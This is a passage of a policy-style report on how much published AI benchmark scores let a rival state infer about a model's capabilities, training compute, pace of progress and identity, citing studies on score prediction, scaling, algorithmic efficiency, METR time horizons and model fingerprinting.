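That range is wide compared with the differences governments care about. On PortBench, CAISI's private software test, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, so a single 27-point interval could contain both scores.

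The method ranks models better than these intervals suggest. It correctly orders 92.1% of pairs that differ by at least five points on a benchmark, and 83.8% of all pairs that aren't tied. But the table runs from tiny models such as Llama 3.2 1B up to GPT-5.5, so many of the pairs are easy to order. The figures don't show how well the method would rank the best American model against the best Chinese one.

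The intervals also supply a realistic starting point for the arithmetic of marginal information. If the errors followed a bell curve, a 90% interval of 27 points would mean a standard deviation of about 8.2. A published score with an error of 5 points would then reduce the analyst's uncertainty about that test to

1 / √(1/8.2² + 1/5²) ≈ 4.3 points

The score roughly halves the uncertainty about the test itself but adds much less to the estimate of the model's overall strength. If every score were equally informative and had independent errors, the uncertainty about overall strength would shrink with the square root of the number of scores. A sixth score would reduce it by about 9%, and a thirty-first by less than 2%. Real errors are partly shared between tests, which makes the gain even smaller.

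One more ordinary score is redundant in the sense that it adds almost nothing to a rival's estimate of a model's general strength. It may still add a good deal to what the rival knows about whether the model can do one particular thing.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also trained a second, small model to estimate each prediction's likely error before the true score is known, using signs such as how much different prediction methods disagree. For the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated error, the median actual error was 1.83 points. A government could run the same check before releasing a score to see whether a rival could already have predicted it.

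### Which scores come as a surprise

Scores are hard to predict on benchmarks that few models have taken. In one experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied how many models' scores on a benchmark they gave the method. The typical 80% interval was 32 points wide with five models' scores and 23 points wide with 20. Scores are also hard to predict on benchmarks where they vary widely between models, and on benchmarks that don't correlate closely with any other.

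Prediction errors differ about 40-fold between the easiest and hardest models to predict. Errors are larger for weak models, models that do not reason step by step, models with few published scores, and models with no close peer. High-scoring models are generally easier to predict, but a new frontier model that is well ahead of everything else has no close peer. The study warns that its method is unreliable in that case, which is also the one a rival state would care about most.

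A developer that withheld all its mathematics scores might still reveal its model's mathematical ability through its science and coding scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found no clear change in the prediction error when they removed every other benchmark on the same subject as the target. But their experiment covered only 43 benchmarks and could have missed a difference.

Of the paper's 132 benchmarks, 127 have at least one other benchmark whose scores correlate with theirs at 0.85 or more, positively or negatively. But some of these correlations rest on only five models, which makes them weaker evidence of redundancy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that a test of office work and a test of web search correlate at 0.99 across five frontier models, and they attribute this to the choice of models. With five data points, two unrelated benchmarks would reach 0.85 by chance about 7% of the time,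 so an analyst who tries a hundred candidates should expect several such matches even if all of them are unrelated.

The hardest benchmark to match is a suite of safety tests, whose highest correlation with any other benchmark is 0.62. Such tests measure how a model behaves rather than how dangerous its skills are. Tests of finding details in very long texts and of answering health questions are also among the five hardest to match.

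Scores on a completely new test are even harder to predict, because the table has no column for it. When CAISI first published PortBench scores, there were no earlier public results on that test to predict them from. With four models' scores available, a fifth model's score would be easier to predict. The first results on a private test thus reveal something about the test as well as the models, and help an analyst predict every later result.

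*CivWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models forecast events in simulated worlds, and it suggests how much a general score can miss on a new kind of task. Its overall score correlates at 0.76 with the Artificial Analysis index, so the index accounts for about 58% of the variation (0.76 squared). The parts of the test that score a model's beliefs are nearly uncorrelated with the index, so an analyst who knew only a model's general strength could predict little about its results on them.

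A score that is hard to predict may reveal little about anything else. Smola illustrates this with an imaginary set of benchmarks that includes three near-identical chemistry tests and one outlier that correlates with nothing. The score on one chemistry test predicts the scores on the other two. The outlier's score is the hardest to predict, but it doesn't help predict any other. Once a government has published one chemistry score, publishing the other two reveals almost nothing new. Publishing the outlier's score reveals only one skill, and whether that matters depends on the skill.

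### Whether this carries over to dangerous skills

The scores a government most wants to protect are often those for skills such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. The public table gives only weak evidence about how predictable these scores are, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested their method by hiding scores that somebody had chosen to publish. Scores that developers and governments withhold may well be different, and some may be secret because they are surprising. Dropping the models and benchmarks with few scores probably matters less, since the median error was still only 4.9 points with them included.

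The table includes at least one cyber benchmark, CyberGym, but the headline error pools it with 132 others. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro provide a small test of whether cyber scores can be predicted from other scores. Opus 4.6 led DeepSeek by 14 points on cyber tasks, a gap that an analyst who had seen only the two models' similar science and mathematics scores would not have expected. The abstract puzzles and the private software test showed a gap of similar size, so the cyber result was predictable from some benchmarks but not others. Two models are too few to settle the question, especially as DeepSeek's cyber score is partly an estimate.

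Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to forecast a cyber score from general measures. They predicted a model's Elo rating, a measure of strength based on people's votes, from its release date, and then predicted its benchmark scores from the rating. They used this method to forecast results on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, as well as on SWE-bench Verified and a test of machine-learning research. But they had checked the method on 38 models from a general leaderboard, so the check is only weak evidence of how well it works for cyber skills.

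Pimpale and colleagues' software forecast can at least be compared with later results. They expected that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, and that agents with little elicitation would solve 54%. CAISI later measured 79% for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. That is nearer the upper forecast, but the two forecasts are 33 points apart, so an analyst would still learn a lot from the actual score.

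In biology, it is less clear what a general score would have to predict. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews studies of "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone attempting dangerous work. These studies use written questions, computer analysis or real laboratories, and the review warns against comparing their estimates directly or extrapolating from a single benchmark. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. It also notes that states may get less relative help from a model than amateurs do, because they already have experts. But even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms, according to the review, when a state combines it with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories. An analyst who could predict a model's written biology score exactly would still not know how much the model helps in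 such a laboratory.

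## Estimating computing power and pace of progress from scores

A rival that knows how good a model is may also want to know how much computing power was used to train it, since that would indicate how many advanced chips the other side can bring together for one project. Developers of closed models often don't disclose this amount. Larger training runs have generally produced better models, so an analyst might try to estimate the computing power from the model's score.

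### From compute to score and back again

Researchers describe the link between compute and performance with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to models of different sizes that share one training method. A widely used one by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), on which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) builds, predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next word of a text:

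L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. The other letters are constants. Training takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

An analyst abroad usually sees benchmark scores, not the loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connected scores to compute directly. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They first combined 1,324 published scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability number C for each model. GPT-4 gets 1.60, GPT-4.5 gets 2.09 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then related C to training compute F:

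C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k is how much capability increases with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

Turning the formula round gives the ratio of two models' compute:

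F₂ / F₁ = e^((C₂ − C₁) / k)

This only works if b is the same for both models, which is roughly true within one family. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a similar relationship to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, and finds that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as expected from its compute, or better.

GPT-5 does not fit the formula. It scores 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, which implies that its training used e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28, times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it very likely used less than GPT-4.5. An analyst who relied on the formula would have estimated OpenAI's training run at many times its real size.

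The formula is also very sensitive to small errors because it puts the capability gap in an exponent. Ho and colleagues got slopes from 0.12 to 0.20 for the three Llama generations, so the estimate of 28 could be anywhere from 16 to 106. Error in the score matters just as much. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 was about 10 index points wide. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart on that index and 1.05 units apart on the scale used here, so 10 points is roughly 0.45 units, which corresponds to a 15-fold range in compute.

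### Why GPT-5 could do more with less

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers improve its behaviour and skills, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at problems. Until recently, according to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found how to use far more reinforcement learning effectively, which produced "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering.

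Epoch estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on post-training stays at $2 million. The tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. According to Epoch, OpenAI used a smaller model than GPT-4.5 for GPT-5 because it was short of time and could not yet apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

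That may have been temporary. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, once the company had learned to do more post-training. Epoch also notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models took less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. The largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat the others. Even a perfect estimate of the compute behind a country's best score could therefore miss its largest training run.

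An estimate based on scores would also miss most of the country's computing power. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports, from press accounts, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to serving customers or to the final training of released models. Epoch's argument about GPT-5 concerns only the final training run. Epoch thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

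Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different error. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Compute estimates usually include only the small model's training. If developers distil a foreign model, a high score may therefore reflect compute that their own country never had.

### How quickly algorithms improve

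Methods improve even without a sudden change like the introduction of reasoning models. Researchers measure this improvement by how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year. If reaching that level took 90 units of compute last year and would take 30 today, efficiency has tripled.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the most cited estimate. It adds yearly growth in "effective" data and "effective" model size to Hoffmann's formula, and finds the growth rates that best fit past results. Across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for the same performance halved every 8.4 months, according to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two similar estimates, one based on the falling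 price of running open models and the other a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

Ho and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure from their capability scale. Using the average slope from the Llama models, they calculated b for each leading model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Their range is 1 (no progress) to 50. The central figure is 9 for the models with the best algorithms at each date, whatever their size.

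The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each fixed level it considers on the Artificial Analysis index, the paper draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a level falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

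| Estimate | Models covered | Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | To 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | To 2025 | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI, median of levels | 2023–2025 | 16-fold | Overall guess 20, from 2 to 200 |
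| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 57-fold | As above |

None of these estimates is very solid. The twelve lines behind MIRI's figures have slopes from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and the weights in the average are subjective. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which took a great deal of compute for what they could do. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×, and the reader withdrew the claim. Two other objections still stand. Newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute on each answer.

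The low estimate also has problems. Anson Ho, who worked on both of the other studies, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that the 2024 paper treated all developers as equally efficient at any one date. He cites a calculation by a critic, Parker Whitfill, that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

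This disagreement greatly affects an analyst's estimate of computing power. Suppose an American model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a Chinese model matches its score a year later. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the Chinese model took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it improves 60-fold, the figure is 1.7 × 10²⁴. The score alone therefore leaves a 20-fold range, which would grow to 400-fold if the Chinese model matched the score two years later.

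Part of this range comes from measuring different things. MIRI's figure is about catching up, where a follower can distil the leader's model, train on synthetic data from it, and copy methods that already work. A developer that reaches a new level first has none of these shortcuts. An American analyst who sees a Chinese model match an old American score should therefore lean towards the high estimates, and a Chinese analyst who sees a record American score should lean towards the low ones.

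The size of the rival's training runs may matter too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual formula is wrong because algorithmic progress so far has mostly helped large runs. Ho describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The trend would reach a gain of over 20,000 times if extended to 10²³ FLOP, but the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short. If the pattern holds, a country short of chips gains less from the same published idea, and applying one yearly rate of algorithmic progress to both countries would be misleading.

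### Developers differ as well

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, came from training compute, from methods the whole field shared, and from the developer's own methods. A tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

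Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models. DeepSeek got an estimated 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. If a DeepSeek model and a Microsoft model had the same score, the DeepSeek model would typically have used about 26 times as much compute. Knowing the developer still leaves a model's compute uncertain, because models from a single company also differ widely, with the company's most efficient tenth getting at least 41 times as much out of their compute as its least efficient tenth.

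The same study's results for the best models are more encouraging. It attributes 77% of the top model's score to compute in the first year and 88% in the last period, when the top model was GPT-4.5. An analyst might therefore hope that record scores are a good guide to compute.

That hope needs some discounting, because the paper may well have overestimated GPT-4.5's compute and so given scale too much credit. It reports that the top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, apparently starting from Llama 2 70B. Training that model, with 70 billion parameters and about 2 trillion tokens, took roughly 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying by 5,000 gives 4 × 10²⁷, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that the largest training runs have likely passed 10²⁶. The paper's data also end before GPT-5, the clearest exception.

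### The same model with a bigger budget

A model can score higher without further training if the tester lets it work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of this effect. The team, mostly from UK AISI, ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks with the same agent software, and added results from two earlier cyber tests.

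Token budgets were raised to between 5 million and 30 million per attempt, and each model could replace old parts of its working notes with a summary when they grew too long. The model could also submit up to 999 answers. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and five times without it.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
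|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks differ greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve tasks, so each task is worth about 8 points. The cyber evidence is stronger. On 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. Most published cyber scores use smaller budgets, so an analyst should treat them as lower limits on what the model could do for a government willing to pay for more tokens.

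Feedback can affect a score as much as the budget does. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model keep submitting answers raised its score by 25.2 points when it was told which were wrong, and by 9.3 points when it was not. Two testers could therefore easily publish scores 15 points apart for the same model and both describe their method as "multiple attempts".

An analyst who didn't know about such differences could mistake them for differences in training compute. A developer would need about four times the training compute to raise a score from 50% to 62%, roughly the average gain in the top two rows, based on the slope that Mertens and colleagues found. Their slope comes from a different exam, so the conversion is rough.

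GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, received two very different scores on the same test. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the foundation's puzzle sets, and published both results on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. On the same slope as before, the gap between the scores would correspond to a hundred-million-fold difference in training compute, but the formula breaks down near 100%, where a tiny change in the score produces a huge change in the odds.

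Testers can prevent some of these mistakes by publishing the token budget with the score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend also reporting the score at a range of budgets. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so a comparison at one small budget can understate progress. Reporting the range would help a rival as much as anyone else. Unlike a single score, a curve that is still rising at the largest budget shows that the model could score higher with more tokens.

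Cost per task can also help a rival estimate a model's size. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives a price per token, and large models generally cost more to run. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, reports that OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for the smaller GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token. It describes this as a probable sign of GPT-4.5's size. The evidence is weak because prices also include profit or subsidy. Cost per task would be more useful to a rival if the public could not buy the model, since models on sale already have public price lists.

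### How fast the other side is moving

Estimating the pace of progress is easier than estimating compute, because the analyst doesn't need to know how the developer achieved each score. Analysts usually plot the scores of record-setting models by release date and fit a line. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their capability scale (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

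Epoch AI put the rate of progress on the Epoch index at about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later estimate, using data to September 2026, was 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and thirteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 167, a rate of about 16 points a year. Because progress has been steady, each newly published score usually changes the estimate very little.

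One more published score adds little to an estimate of the pace of progress. Suppose an analyst has nine quarterly scores covering two years, each about 3 points from the true trend. The estimated rate of progress then has an error of about 1.5 points a year. A tenth score, one quarter later, reduces that error to about 1.3 points a year.

A rival may care more about a change of pace, which is harder to detect. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress and found that their method usually noticed it within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% belief that the other side has sped up, and the method never misses a real change. After an alarm, the belief should rise to

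0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 23%

Applied to the real record, the method finds a break in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, just short of the method's threshold of a doubling. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents, measures progress in units that are easier to picture. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "50% time horizon" is about three and a half hours for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues could predict the horizon from their scale of general capability with a simple formula that explained 85% of the variation, so a rival with the public leaderboards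 could estimate it even if METR published nothing.

The doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) depend heavily on the starting year.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Estimates of the pace of progress depend on the tasks used. When METR changed its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models themselves had not changed. Its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the measured growth between them was faster. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%.

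The most recent estimates are the least certain. METR needs tasks that a model often fails in order to locate the point where it succeeds half the time, and it is running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reports a first estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not believe the upper figure and attributed it to the shortage of long tasks.

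METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it gives the value for Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". METR also described the figures it published in June 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. A foreign analyst can tell from these figures that progress has continued, but not whether it has sped up or slowed down.

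The recent pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that puts the growth at about 10-fold a year, expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the budget. Epoch made a similar argument about GPT-5. An analyst who extends the trend since 2024 assumes that developers will find another way to sustain the pace.

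### Counting chips instead

A state that mainly wants to estimate computing power has better evidence than scores. Satellite images show the size of a data centre and its cooling equipment, grid connections limit how much power it can draw, and sales records help show how many chips a company has bought. Some of this information is already public. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre by power, at about 946 megawatts.

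The arithmetic from chips to compute is simple. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. A hundred thousand of them, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, would perform

10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

If the true speed is between 30% and 50% and the run lasts between 60 and 120 days, the largest estimate is about 3.3 times the smallest. This is much narrower than the 20-fold range from matching a score a year later. Miscounting the chips would widen the range, but a state with satellites and customs data can probably keep that error fairly small, at least for large sites in open countries. Smuggled chips and rented foreign servers are harder to count.

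Physical evidence shows what a country could train but not what it did train, because the same chips might be running experiments or serving customers. The size of the largest site also does not set a firm limit on the computing power used to train one model. An OpenAI engineer quoted in the notes on GPT-4.5 said that no single cluster had enough compute for that model, so the company trained it across several.

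Counting chips also becomes less useful as a capability ages. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, warns that as efficiency improves, developers will be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years, over the same training time. A satellite analyst could easily overlook 1,000 chips, but a published score would at least show that somebody had trained such a model.

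A rival learns more about computing power from chips and buildings than from scores. But if it already has a good estimate of the compute, it can use a score to estimate the quality of the other side's algorithms and data, which satellites cannot photograph. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, this quality is b, the only unknown left once C and F are known. An error of a factor of three in F shifts b by 0.168 × ln(3), or about 0.18 units, equivalent to roughly seven months of average algorithmic progress. The rival could therefore probably detect a two-year lead in methods, but not a lead of a few months.

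## Experiments in recognising an unnamed model

Testers sometimes publish a score without naming the model. The International Network has used labels such as "Model A" to "Model F" in its joint tests, and UK AISI has reported results for unnamed models. Whether this hides anything depends on what else the tester publishes. An outsider might recognise a model from the text it writes or from its pattern of scores across several benchmarks, or might work out a hidden score by subtracting one published average from another. Researchers have tested recognition from text many times, but there is very little evidence about the other two methods.

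### Recognising a model by what it writes

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker on LMArena could recognise a favoured model from its replies and always vote for it. They used 22 models from the leaderboard. Asking "Who are you?" worked more than 90% of the time for every model they evaluated this way. But the models usually gave only a family name, such as "Llama", and LMArena discards votes from chats in which a model names itself.

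The team therefore also trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into groups. They wrote or collected 200 prompts in each of eight categories, including English chat, Persian chat and mathematics, and gathered 50 replies to each prompt from each model. For each prompt and target model, a classifier learned to tell the target's replies from a mixture of the other models' replies. It used only how often each word appeared, not word order. It was right 92% to 96% of the time on English chat, and more than 95% of the time with the best prompts. Using only the number of words in a reply gave 67% to 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

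A figure of 95% sounds more decisive than it is, because the classifier only has to decide between "the target" and "some other model". Suppose each of 22 models is equally likely to have written a reply, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. When it reports a match, the chance that the match is correct is

0.95 / (0.95 + 21 × 0.05) ≈ 48%

A second match on a different prompt would raise this to about 94% if the errors are independent. Someone trying to cheat therefore needs only a few replies.

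Naming the exact model out of a long list is harder. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, did it with one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Parikh first recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, and then estimated how likely a model was to give a new answer:

P(answer) = (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V)

Here n is the number of times the model gave that answer before, N is the number of its recorded answers to that question, and V is one more than the number of different answers from all the models. Suppose V is 20, and one model said "petrichor" in all six of its recorded answers while another said it in none of its six. The formula gives 76% for the first model and 1.25% for the second, so a single "petrichor" makes the first model 61 times as likely as the second. Multiplying these probabilities over many questions soon makes one model the clear favourite.

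Parikh identified the exact model 54.5% of the time with ten answers and 92.5% of the time with 40, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Parikh also ran a blind test on ten models, accessed through another hosting company under code names. The method identified all ten with the full list of 96 questions and eight with the best twenty.

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, compared the probabilities a language model gives to every possible next token, a finer measure than the words it produces. Their "fingerprint" of a model is the set of these probabilities on 1,024 fixed prompts. They used it to check whether hosting companies serve open-weight models faithfully, on a scale where 100 means identical to a reference copy. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, 13 services that ran the model with 16-bit numbers averaged 99.7, and six that had compressed it to 8-bit numbers averaged 92.1. The method can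 therefore distinguish two copies of the same model. But Gao and colleagues did not try to identify an unknown model, and their test needs a reference copy.

Parikh's method has a similar limit, because it always picks one of the 94 models on its list. The method would identify an unreleased model as whichever listed model it most resembles. That might still reveal the developer, if new models resemble the developer's older ones. For example, one hosting company's copy of Kimi K2.5 best matched the older Kimi K2. Parikh also cites FLIPS, a method that can answer "none of these". It was right 90% of the time across 237 model versions, compared with 96% when the true answer was always on the list.

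A tester or developer can make recognition harder by giving the model extra instructions. A short instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant" lowered the accuracy of Parikh's method by 6 to 9 points, and an invented persona lowered it by 9 to 16. Asking more questions restored much of the lost accuracy.

These methods all need text written by the model, so a reader who sees only "Model C solved 61%" cannot use them. Transcripts are much riskier to publish. Their readers can't choose the questions, but they could give the same tasks to every commercially available model and see whose answers most resemble the transcripts.

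Experiments with image generators suggest that recognising a model doesn't require choosing the question. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, recognised 22 image models without any control over the prompts. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) reports about 87% accuracy, against about 5% by chance. The method generates several pictures with each known model from the same prompt, averages the numerical descriptions of each model's pictures, and picks the model whose average is closest to the unknown picture. Some prompts separated every model perfectly and others only a fifth of them, so how well a transcript identifies a model would probably depend heavily on its content.

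### Unnamed models before their release

Developers often let the public try a new model before they put their name to it. Singh and colleagues looked for developers doing this on LMArena by asking the models who they were. Their script then asked a question that should end in a tie, such as the capital of England. It collected 5,864 pairs of replies between January and March 2025, and they traced many unnamed versions to Meta this way. About 500 more pairs, from LMArena's leaderboard for models that read images, helped them find another 35 private models.

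Traffic patterns can also reveal a model's identity. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, sent 100 queries to LMArena on 13 October 2024. They later found that the Yi-Lightning family, released on 15 October, had written 20% of the replies, more than any other family. They assume that the site had early access to these models and showed them more often to collect enough votes.

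In 2026 several Chinese companies released unnamed models on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models through one account. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), lists the first three models below.

| Code name | Appeared in 2026 | Developer | Later identified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | February | Z.ai | Early version of GLM-5 |
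| Hunter Alpha | March | Xiaomi | Early version of MiMo-V2-Pro |
| Elephant Alpha | April | Ant Group's Inclusion AI | Ling-2.6-flash |
| Ox Alpha | August | Z.ai | A Z.ai model |

Many people thought Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's next model. According to TVN24's *Potężny model wywołał poruszenie. Zagadka dla branży*, a Polish report based on Reuters, the model described itself as Chinese and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date as DeepSeek's chatbot. One engineer said its reasoning style was probably the strongest clue. Another, Umur Ozkul, doubted the match because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's models. About a week after it appeared, the model turned out to be Xiaomi's, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*.

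People had more success identifying Ox Alpha. Business Today's *What is Ox Alpha?* mentions both Z.ai and Microsoft as suspects. Programmers noticed that the model split text into tokens much as Z.ai's models do. *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha*, from the Cypriot outlet Politis, reports that someone also sent the model a deliberately faulty request and received an error message that pointed to Z.ai's servers. Z.ai confirmed that the model was its own on 26 August, six days after it appeared.

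Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that identifying a model is much harder when nobody has it on their list of candidates. Thousands of people could question Hunter Alpha as much as they liked, and the most popular guess was still wrong. A foreign analyst who has only a score has far less evidence than they did.

### Matching a row of scores

An analyst could try to recognise an unnamed model by its results on several benchmarks. The simplest method compares the unnamed row of scores with every row in a public table and picks the nearest. For each benchmark, the analyst subtracts the public score r from the unnamed score x, squares the result, adds up the squares and takes the root:

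distance = √(Σ (x − r)²)

The example below uses four benchmarks from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and an invented unnamed model.

| Model | Cyber | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench | FrontierScience | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | 33 | 73 | 43 | 75 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32 | 74 | 44 | 74 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32 | 73 | 41 | 74 | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 46 | 79 | 60 | 72 | 22.4 |
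| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 81 | 78 | 79 | 52.4 |

The analyst can safely rule out Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. But the two remaining candidates come from different countries, and the gap between their distances is too small to tell them apart, because two runs of the same test can easily differ by more.

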